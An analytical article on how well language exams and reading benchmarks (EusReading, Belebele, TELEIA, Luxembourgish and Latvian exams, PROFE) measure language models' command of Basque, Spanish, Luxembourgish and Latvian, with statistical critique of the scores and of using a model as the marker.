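The gap between EusReading and Belebele scores is misleading when scores are very low or very high. Latxa 7B scored slightly below chance on EusReading and could hardly have done worse, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little room to improve on Belebele. Correcting for guessing helps with the low scores. After this correction, Latxa 70B scored 33% on EusReading and 62% on Belebele, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 67% and 88%.

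Length is the most obvious explanation for the lower scores on EusReading. Its passages average 5,340 characters, compared with 584 in Belebele, so a model has to find the answer in nine times as much text. Prompts could also be too long for the first Latxa models. Etxaniz and colleagues report 4.17 billion tokens for 1.22 billion Basque words, or 3.4 tokens per word. At seven or eight characters per word, including the space, an average passage takes up 2,300 to 2,600 tokens. A worked example of the same length doubles that, and the total exceeds the 4,096-token sequences used to train Latxa. If the software cut off the start of the prompt, the models lost part of the example. GPT-4 Turbo accepts far longer inputs and still scored 14.8 points lower on EusReading, so the token limit can't be the whole explanation.

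The questions are also harder. EusReading comes from a C1 exam, and its options average 67 characters, against 28 in Belebele. One passage is about Ernest Hemingway's last visit to Bilbao, when a bull gored the bullfighter Ordóñez. The question asks what happened on 24 August 1960, and the four options mix the same few people, the bull, a newspaper photograph and the city, so a reader has to work out who did what on which day. Belebele's writers avoided questions that need several steps.

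Translation may matter as well. Belebele's Basque text was translated from English, so its phrasing and subjects may be closer to what models trained mostly on English have seen. EusReading's passages were written for Basque readers. On BertaQA, a trivia test, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 83.5% of the questions on world topics and 53.5% of those on Basque topics. The gap should be smaller on a reading test, because the passage supplies the facts.

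The 2024 models saw five worked examples for Belebele but only one for EusReading. The first Latxa models weren't trained to follow instructions, so they depended on examples to learn the task. Sainz and colleagues describe a setting with five examples for their tests in general. If that included EusReading, the number of examples can't explain the Llama models' gaps of 17 and 24 points.

The two tests differ in all four ways, so these data can't separate the four explanations, but some simple experiments could. Running Belebele with one example would measure the effect of the examples. Cutting each EusReading passage to the part a question needs, as Berzak and colleagues did with OneStopQA, would measure the effect of length. Translating EusReading carefully into English would show how much of the difficulty lies in the questions, because strong models read English well.

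### Do the two tests still separate models?

In 2024, Belebele was the better test for weak models. Ten of the 14 models that Etxaniz and colleagues tried scored clearly above chance on it, but only six did on EusReading. EusReading scores below about 30% are almost useless for telling which model reads Basque better.

For stronger models, EusReading and Belebele are about equally useful for telling models apart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the new Latxa 70B by 8.4 points on EusReading (margin of error 5.5) and by 3.2 points on Belebele (margin of error 2.4), so chance probably doesn't explain either lead. It led GPT-4o by 3.0 points on EusReading and 1.3 on Belebele, both within the margin of error. EusReading spreads the scores further apart, but Belebele has two and a half times as many questions, which makes its margin of error smaller. Belebele also has at most two questions per passage, so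 questions that share a passage reduce its precision less.

Claude's 87.39% isn't a possible score on 352 items, since 307 right answers give 87.22% and 308 give 87.50%. It matches 305 right answers out of 349, so the calculation probably left out a few replies.

Belebele leaves models little room to improve in Basque. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 52 of the 900 questions, and its score of 94.2% is within the 93.1% to 99.5% range that Bandarkar and colleagues estimate for people reading English. EusReading leaves more room, but nobody knows how many of its items are faulty. All the models in the 2025 comparison date from 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Belebele probably can no longer rank the best of these in Basque, and EusReading may be close to that limit.

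*Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices* (2025) found that, among models small enough to run on a laptop, the 8-billion-parameter Latxa trailed its strongest rival on Belebele in Basque, even though the rival had no special training in the language. *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025) ranked 50 open models on 66 test sets in the languages of Spain, including EusReading and Belebele for Basque. The ranking counts the tests on which a model placed in the top ten, so it is a poor measure of reading alone. The paper also limits the worked examples to 2,048 tokens, roughly the length of one EusReading passage.

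### What each kind does better

Only a parallel set, which has the same questions in every language, allows a direct comparison between languages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.7% on Belebele in English, 87.9% in Spanish and 73.9% in Basque. Because the questions are the same apart from changes made in translation, most of the difference must come from the language. After extra training in Basque, the model's score rose to 83.0% in Basque but fell to 90.9% in English and 85.1% in Spanish, declines that an exam set in Basque alone would have missed.

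Bandarkar and colleagues also used the parallel text to find out what limited a model's scores. Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model averaged 44.1% over 91 languages, and 57.1% when a program first translated the questions into English. The model could therefore answer many questions in English that it could not answer in the original language. Because the text in every language except English is translated, Bandarkar and colleagues warn that scores in other languages may not be strictly comparable with those in English.

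Exam sets use text written for readers of the language, at a level that examiners set for people. EusReading's C1 label gives a rough idea of who should be able to answer its questions, which a description like "900 questions on short passages" does not. There is some evidence that tests written in the language are closer to what its speakers value. Sainz and colleagues had about 1,680 Basque speakers compare models' replies, and the benchmarks that best matched their preferences were originally written in Basque, such as BertaQA and a set of grammar and vocabulary items from the EGA exams. They do not list EusReading among these. La Leaderboard's organisers also prefer original material, which makes up 55% of their sets, and accept machine translations only after a proficient speaker has revised them. The weakness of exam sets is that each covers one language and is usually small.

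A generated set costs little enough to make that it can cover languages with neither an exam set nor a translation. Its users can also check the questions against their articles, which the fluency survey did not do. If a speaker of the language checks 100 questions and finds ten wrong answers, the share of wrong answers in the whole set is probably between 6% and 17%. After an afternoon of such checking, a developer could tell whether a score of 55% reflects a weak model or a faulty test.

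## What does a high score say about a model's command of the language?

A person who passes a C1 reading paper in Basque can probably also write a letter in Basque, follow the radio news and choose the right case ending most of the time. Employers and universities rely on this inference when they accept a certificate. It is usually sound because learners pick up these skills together, from the same lessons, books and conversations. Even so, exam boards test more than reading. SIELE, a Spanish certificate backed by Instituto Cervantes and three universities, has separate tests of reading, listening, writing and speaking, according to FEDELE's *Servicio Internacional de Evaluación de la Lengua Española*.

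Validity is testers' term for how well a score supports a conclusion, such as that the test-taker knows the language. The same score can support that conclusion for a person but not for a model, because models acquire their skills differently. Basque makes up 0.035% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and English makes up 46%, about 1,300 times as much. A model may have learned mainly from English how to keep track of who did what or rule out an implausible option. It can then use those skills on a Basque text that it only half understands.

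### Reading scores and knowledge of the language

In 2024, Etxaniz and colleagues tested the same models on Basque reading and on EusProficiency, their set of short language questions from the C1 exams. Latxa 70B, which had extra training in Basque, got 60.65% of the EusProficiency questions right, and GPT-4 Turbo got 56.70%. This lead is about twice the margin of error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But GPT-4 Turbo did better on the reading tests, leading by 19 points on Belebele and 25 on EusReading.

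The model that knew more Basque was not the better reader, so the two kinds of score don't reflect a single ability. Etxaniz and colleagues conclude that linguistic competence in a language doesn't determine what a model can do in it. Their trivia results support this conclusion: GPT-4 Turbo answered 84.7% of the Basque questions on mathematics and computing correctly and Latxa answered 46.6%, probably because a little Basque is enough to understand the questions and the rest is reasoning.

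The weaker models show the split more clearly. The table gives the share of items that each model could answer, after correction for guessing.

| Model | Basque language items (EusProficiency) | Basque reading (Belebele) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2% | 34% |
| Yi 34B | 3% | 39% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 43% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | 88% |
| Latxa 70B | 48% | 62% |

Yi could answer 39% of the reading questions but almost none of the questions about Basque itself. Few human learners would have such a profile. A reading passage contains clues such as names, numbers and words that Basque shares with Spanish and French, and the right answer is usually a sensible one. Such clues don't help with an item that asks which of four spellings is correct. Etxaniz and colleagues scored the OpenAI models differently from the open ones. That difference could have affected Latxa's four-point lead, but it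 can't explain the gap between Yi's two scores.

A model can also score lower than another on reading comprehension but higher on a different test of the same language. XGLM and BLOOM, two small models trained on many languages, chose the right ending for a short Basque story 57% to 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Llama 2 70B, which is much larger and trained mostly on English, scored 51.6%. On Belebele the order reversed, with XGLM at 24%, BLOOM at 27% and Llama 2 at 34%. The prompts may explain part of the reversal, because Belebele's included five worked examples and the story test's had none, and the English-trained models were probably better at learning from examples.

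Spanish has a similar case, although models have far more Spanish text to learn from. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Tests of Spanish as a Foreign Language* (Mayor-Rocher, Melero and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on the 100 questions of TELEIA, which include 36 reading questions modelled on SIELE and 34 questions on word formation and meaning modelled on a Spanish university entrance exam. All eight did better on reading. GPT-4 got 35 of the 36 reading questions right but only 27 of the 34 on words. Llama 2 7B got 20 reading questions right and 11 on words, about what guessing among three options would give on the word questions.

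Some of the word questions test school grammar rather than command of Spanish. One asks whether *médico*, *profesor* and *carpintero* (doctor, teacher and carpenter) are synonyms, hypernyms or co-hyponyms, which a native speaker who has never studied linguistics could easily get wrong. A better test of command is a question about the joke words *cafedemia* and *cafexicación*, which blend *café* with the Spanish for "pandemic" and "poisoning". Mayor-Rocher and colleagues point out that people understand such words naturally, but all eight models got the question wrong.

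Several models also made reading mistakes that don't show in their overall scores. In one text, Julia warns a friend that the mosquitoes are everywhere and bite at any time of day. Six of the eight models wrongly answered that there are few mosquitoes but they bite at any time of day, an option that repeats six words of the text. One of the six was Llama 3 8B, which got 89% of the reading questions right. The reading part soon became too easy to measure much further progress in newer models. Llama 3.1 scored 100% on it, compared with 56% for Llama 2.

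In Luxembourgish, models can do well on the reading questions of an exam and poorly on its idioms or grammar. In the study by Lothritz and Cabot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 88.4% of the reading questions right, but only 9 of the 21 questions on idioms. DeepSeek-R1, which was slightly worse at reading, got 17 idioms right. The large models also had trouble with adjective endings. One item asks for the missing word in a sentence about skating on frozen ponds in winter. The options are *zougefruer*, *zougefruerene*, *zougefruerenen* and *zougefréieren*, all forms of the verb for "freeze over". A reader can understand the sentence without knowing which form belongs in it.

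### Do the levels mean the same for models?

CEFR levels are cumulative for people, so an examiner would expect someone who passes at B2 to also pass at A2. The models' Luxembourgish results follow the levels only roughly. Six of the eight large models scored at least 89% on the A1 paper, and only DeepSeek-R1 scored above 70% on the C2 paper. But Llama 3.1 405B scored 39.4% at A2 and 59.8% at B2, a gap too wide to be explained by sampling error.

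In Lothritz and Cabot's results table, 23 of the 45 models also did better at B2 than at B1, while 18 did worse and four scored zero on both exam papers. The pattern is much clearer among the large models, where seven of the eight did better at B2. The difference may only be a peculiarity of those two exam papers.

Exam boards set levels by what learners find hard, such as rare words, long sentences and abstract subjects. But for a model trained on plenty of German, an abstract word may be easy if there is a related German word, and an everyday idiom may be hard if German has nothing similar. Lothritz and Cabot found that models were worse at idioms and native words, which are difficult to infer from other languages.

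In Spanish, errors don't rise clearly with CEFR level either. On the exercises that Platas and colleagues collected before PROFE 2025, their models made more errors at C1 and C2, but the multiple-choice part of that collection had only five exercises at those levels. On the official test, they saw no consistent drop in performance at higher levels. They take this as a sign that the models are already highly competent in Spanish, and attribute the remaining errors to complexity, ambiguity or long texts. It is equally plausible that the CEFR levels describe difficulties these models no longer have. Either way, it is safer to say that a model passed a C1 paper than that it has C1 Spanish.

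### Does an exam score predict writing?

Lothritz and Cabot tested whether models that do well in exams also write well. They averaged each of the 45 models' results over the six Luxembourgish exams, so the score covers vocabulary, grammar and listening transcripts as well as reading. The models also wrote headlines for 300 articles from the broadcaster RTL and short descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, marked each text from 0 to 1 for grammar and spelling, and again for adequacy, or how close it came to the real headline or description. Text in any language other than Luxembourgish was supposed to get 0 for grammar.

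The researchers compared the two sets of results with Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. Small models have up to 15 billion parameters and large ones more than 200 billion.

| Writing task and mark | 22 small models | 15 mid-sized models | 8 large models | All 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
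| Description, grammar | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Description, adequacy | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Headline, grammar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Headline, adequacy | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The square of r is the share of the variation in one score that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. Across all 45 models, exam scores account for 7% to 15% of the variation in writing marks. Within the size groups, the share is often 30% to 60%.

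Pooling lowers the correlation because the mid-sized models scored close to zero on the exams, probably because of invalid replies, yet wrote better Luxembourgish than many models with higher exam scores. An invented example with nine models shows the effect:

- Three small models score 20, 30 and 40 on the exam and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 for writing.
- Three mid-sized models score 0, 5 and 10 on the exam and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for writing.
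- Three large models score 70, 80 and 90 on the exam and 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for writing.

Within each group r is exactly 1, but across all nine models it is 0.59, because the mid-sized models have the lowest exam scores but middling writing marks.

For someone who has only a list of exam scores and doesn't know which models gave unreadable replies, the pooled correlation is the right figure to use, and it is weak. If the invalid replies were excluded or repaired, the correlation would probably be closer to those within the groups.

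The correlations within the mid-sized group are hard to interpret because its exam averages run only from 0.3% to 15%. If the differences mostly reflect how often a model copied out an option as instructed, the correlations link writing with following instructions. A similar doubt applies to all the groups, because more capable models tend to do better at everything, and the study can't separate general ability from knowledge of Luxembourgish.

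The figures for the large models are also very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a margin of error for r is to convert it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3) for n models. With eight models the standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.78, and from −0.65 to 0.75 for the correlation of 0.09. The intervals overlap so much that the study can't show whether exams predict descriptions better than headlines. Five of the eight models also have exam averages between 77% and 83%, so the other three largely determine the result.

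Lothritz and Cabot conclude that exams can be useful for assessing how well models generate text. They add that both tasks are kinds of summarising and that the result may not hold for other tasks or languages.

### A model as the marker

One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, marked the writing. The researchers chose it after checking by hand that it did both tasks well with few spelling mistakes, but being able to write a good headline doesn't guarantee reliable marking. A consistent preference is a bigger problem than random errors, which largely cancel out over 300 texts. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet overlooked German-looking word order, for example, every model with that habit would get too high a mark. It may also have favoured the texts of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same company.

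Evidence from other studies is discouraging. *LuxIT* compared the ratings of GPT-5-mini with those of three native speakers on 100 pairs of instructions and answers in Luxembourgish. For linguistic quality, on a three-point scale, the model agreed with the speakers' majority rating on 57 of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

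The reported kappa of 0.12 implies that about 51 matches would have occurred by chance, and the model's ratings matched only slightly more often than that. But the native speakers also agreed little with each other, which suggests that the rating scale was part of the problem.

In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* (Darģis, Bārzdiņš and colleagues, 2024), models marked each other's Latvian essays, ten times each. The marks varied widely between attempts, and their averages didn't correlate with a human expert's marks. The models were worst at judging the quality of the language. Most of the errors they reported weren't errors, and they missed many real ones. Nobody has checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Luxembourgish marks against a panel of native speakers, though it is newer than those models and current models are stronger still.

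### When training raises the exam score

If exam scores measured a general command of the language, training that raised them should also improve performance on other tasks. *LuxIT* tested this by training 14 small models on 209,307 pairs of instructions and answers in Luxembourgish. Their average exam score rose by 5.4 points, and 12 of the 14 improved. The models also took five other Luxembourgish tests, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Nine of the 14 improved on these, but the models that had gained most on the exams were often not among them.

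Ministral 3B gained 21 points on the exams, the most of any model, and its average on the other tests didn't change. Gemma 3 1B lost 22 points on the exams and improved slightly on the other tests. *LuxIT* suggests that the training texts, which came from Wikipedia and news articles, resemble the tidy language of the exams more than that of the other tests, which is untidy.

Ministral's reading score rose from 12.8% to 43.6% after training, but part of that gain may have little to do with Luxembourgish. Guessing on every question should give a score close to 40%, which is far above the first score and only a little below the second. The training may therefore have taught the model mainly to answer in the required form. *LuxIT* also concludes that learning a format and learning a language are separate effects.

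### Passing the Spanish exams

The PROFE competition applies a human pass rule to models, so it comes closest to showing whether a model has passed a language exam. According to *Overview of IberLEF 2025* (González-Barba, Chiruzzo and Jiménez-Zafra, 2025), 19 teams registered for the first edition and eight submitted results. The table compares the best results, all from Platas and colleagues, with the organisers' test of ChatGPT.

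| Exercise | ChatGPT baseline | Best result | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 64% | 95.5% | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Matching | 51% | 95.9% | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Gap-filling | 43% | 93.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

The baseline is probably too low. IberLEF doesn't say which version of ChatGPT the organisers used, and warns that other prompts could give slightly different results. In the TELEIA study, GPT-3.5 had already scored 86% on a published SIELE reading paper. In PROFE itself, Qwen 2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.9% on multiple choice. So the 31-point gap between the baseline and the winner reflects the baseline's set-up as well as progress.

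The set-up can matter even more. Martínez-López, Guerra Saborit and colleagues (2025), in *UC-UCO-CICESE_UT3-Plenitas Team*, used models from the same Qwen family and scored 32.2% on multiple choice (close to chance), 4.9% on matching and 10.2% on gap-filling. They had limited each reply to ten tokens, so a model that began with an explanation would have been cut off before giving an answer. A learner's exam mark rarely depends on a setting like this.

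Published descriptions of the winning system also conflict. In their overview, González-Barba and colleagues credit a combination of small open models with more than 93% on all three exercises. In the winning team's own results, that kind of combination scored 89.7% on multiple choice and 84.3% on matching, and the best scores came from the larger models in the table. Small models still did well, but not as well as the overview reports.

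The 60% pass mark applies to all of an exam's exercises together, and a system's final score is the share of exams it passes. This score requires entering all three types of exercise, which only two teams did. Platas and colleagues' best entries passed 98.55% of the exams. Their reported pass rates all fit a test of 138 exams, so those entries failed two.

The pass rate differs little between strong systems, even when their accuracy differs. An entry that used DeepSeek-R1 throughout passed 135 exams. Another combined small models for two of the three exercises and scored about six points lower on both, yet passed 136. A system can also pass most exams while doing poorly on one type of exercise. One entry matched texts by comparing their embeddings and got only 57.4% of the matching answers right, but it passed 130 exams. Multiple choice accounts for about 58% of the answers in the collection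 and matching for 38%, so a score of 91% on multiple choice easily makes up for 57% on matching.

IberLEF kept the 60% rule for the 2026 edition, which includes images. The competition's pages list no results, and IberLEF refers readers to an overview paper in issue 77 of the journal *Procesamiento del Lenguaje Natural*.

### What a pass leaves untested

A reading exam can't reveal the mistakes a model makes when it writes. Lothritz and Cabot list typical ones in Luxembourgish, including nouns with the wrong gender, German word order, sentences that switch language halfway and violations of the n-rule, which drops a final *n* before many consonants. A model can choose the right answer about a text without applying the n-rule.

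The Latvian school exams show how far a model's skill at answering questions can diverge from its skill at writing. Darģis and colleagues used the 2023 graduation exams, which test school subjects and aren't meant for language learners. They gave the models 72 multiple-choice questions from five subjects, ten times each, and counted a question as right only if all ten answers were. Five models also wrote an essay of 500 to 600 words comparing two texts. A linguist marked the essays by the rules that apply to pupils, from 11 to 60 points.

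| Model | Multiple choice | Essay | Language quality (0–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 67% | 42 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72% | 38 | 13 |
| Mistral Large | 63% | 34 | 7 |
| Qwen2 72B | 72% | 16 | 5 |

Qwen2 and Llama 3.1 had the same multiple-choice score, but the linguist gave Llama 38 points and Qwen2 only 16, because Qwen2's essay was very hard to understand and full of illogical sentences. Darģis and colleagues conclude that understanding didn't correlate with writing. Five models with one essay each are too few to establish a correlation or rule one out, but Qwen2 clearly combined a good test score with bad prose.

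Writing isn't always a model's weaker skill. Gemma 2 scored 42 points for writing, 70% of the maximum, while pupils averaged 56% on the graduation exam as a whole. Ranking the models by their multiple-choice scores would have placed Gemma 2 below Qwen2, even though Gemma 2 wrote better.

None of the benchmarks covers speaking, including pronunciation and the ability to keep a conversation going, although SIELE has a separate speaking test.

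Open questions are missing too. One TELEIA text is an email in which Marina tells Andrea about a collection for a present for Juan, a colleague who is leaving. A model asked who the present is for chooses from three statements. If it had to write the answer itself, it could name the wrong person, give too much information or answer in English, and a marker would have to decide how much each mistake mattered.

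Finally, these exams seldom test whether a reader notices that the text doesn't give an answer. The Spanish question about the day of the party did so by accident, because Friday was missing from its timetable. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that the answer was "just not present", but still got the point for choosing Friday. Someone planning a trip would have found it more useful to be told that the timetable had a gap.

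Plain accuracy gives a model no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank. The c@1 measure from the Entrance Exams task gave some credit for blanks, but PROFE uses accuracy. Test makers could add an option such as "the text does not say" and make it the correct answer for some items. For the library passage, one such question could ask who pays the staff.

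### What a low score says

A low score on a reading exam can be better evidence about a model's writing than a high score. Suppose that 60 of 200 models write acceptable Luxembourgish, and that 57 of those 60 pass the exam, as do 70 of the other 140. Of the 127 models that pass, only 45% write acceptably, so passing is weak evidence of good writing. Of the 73 that fail, only three, or 4%, write acceptably, so failing is strong evidence against it.

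Exams are useful for languages that developers neglect. Lothritz and Cabot included WizardLM 2 7B because it was claimed to be multilingual, but it got only 29% of the Luxembourgish reading questions right, no better than guessing. Hospitals and banks often can't send confidential data to an outside company, so they need a model that runs on their own machines. An exam helps them rule out models that can't read Luxembourgish.

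Exams can also measure progress in languages that have few other benchmarks. Llama 2 70B scored 24.2% on EusProficiency, which is chance level, and 60.65% after the extra Basque training that turned it into Latxa. A gain of 36 points on 5,169 items is far too large to be luck, and it reflects better knowledge of Basque, since the items have no passage from which a model could work out the answer.

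The calculation assumes that models which write well rarely fail the exam, but this was not true of the mid-sized Luxembourgish models. Llama 3 70B would have failed every exam paper, although models of its size often wrote better than models that passed. Before rejecting a model for a low score, a tester should therefore check how many of its replies were invalid and read a few of them.

Lothritz and Cabot add that the whole exam may be the wrong test for a particular job. A model that finds hate speech in a forum doesn't need perfect grammar, so they suggest using only the relevant types of question. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' letters could first look at a model's score on the reading questions, then ask a Luxembourgish speaker to read some of its summaries.
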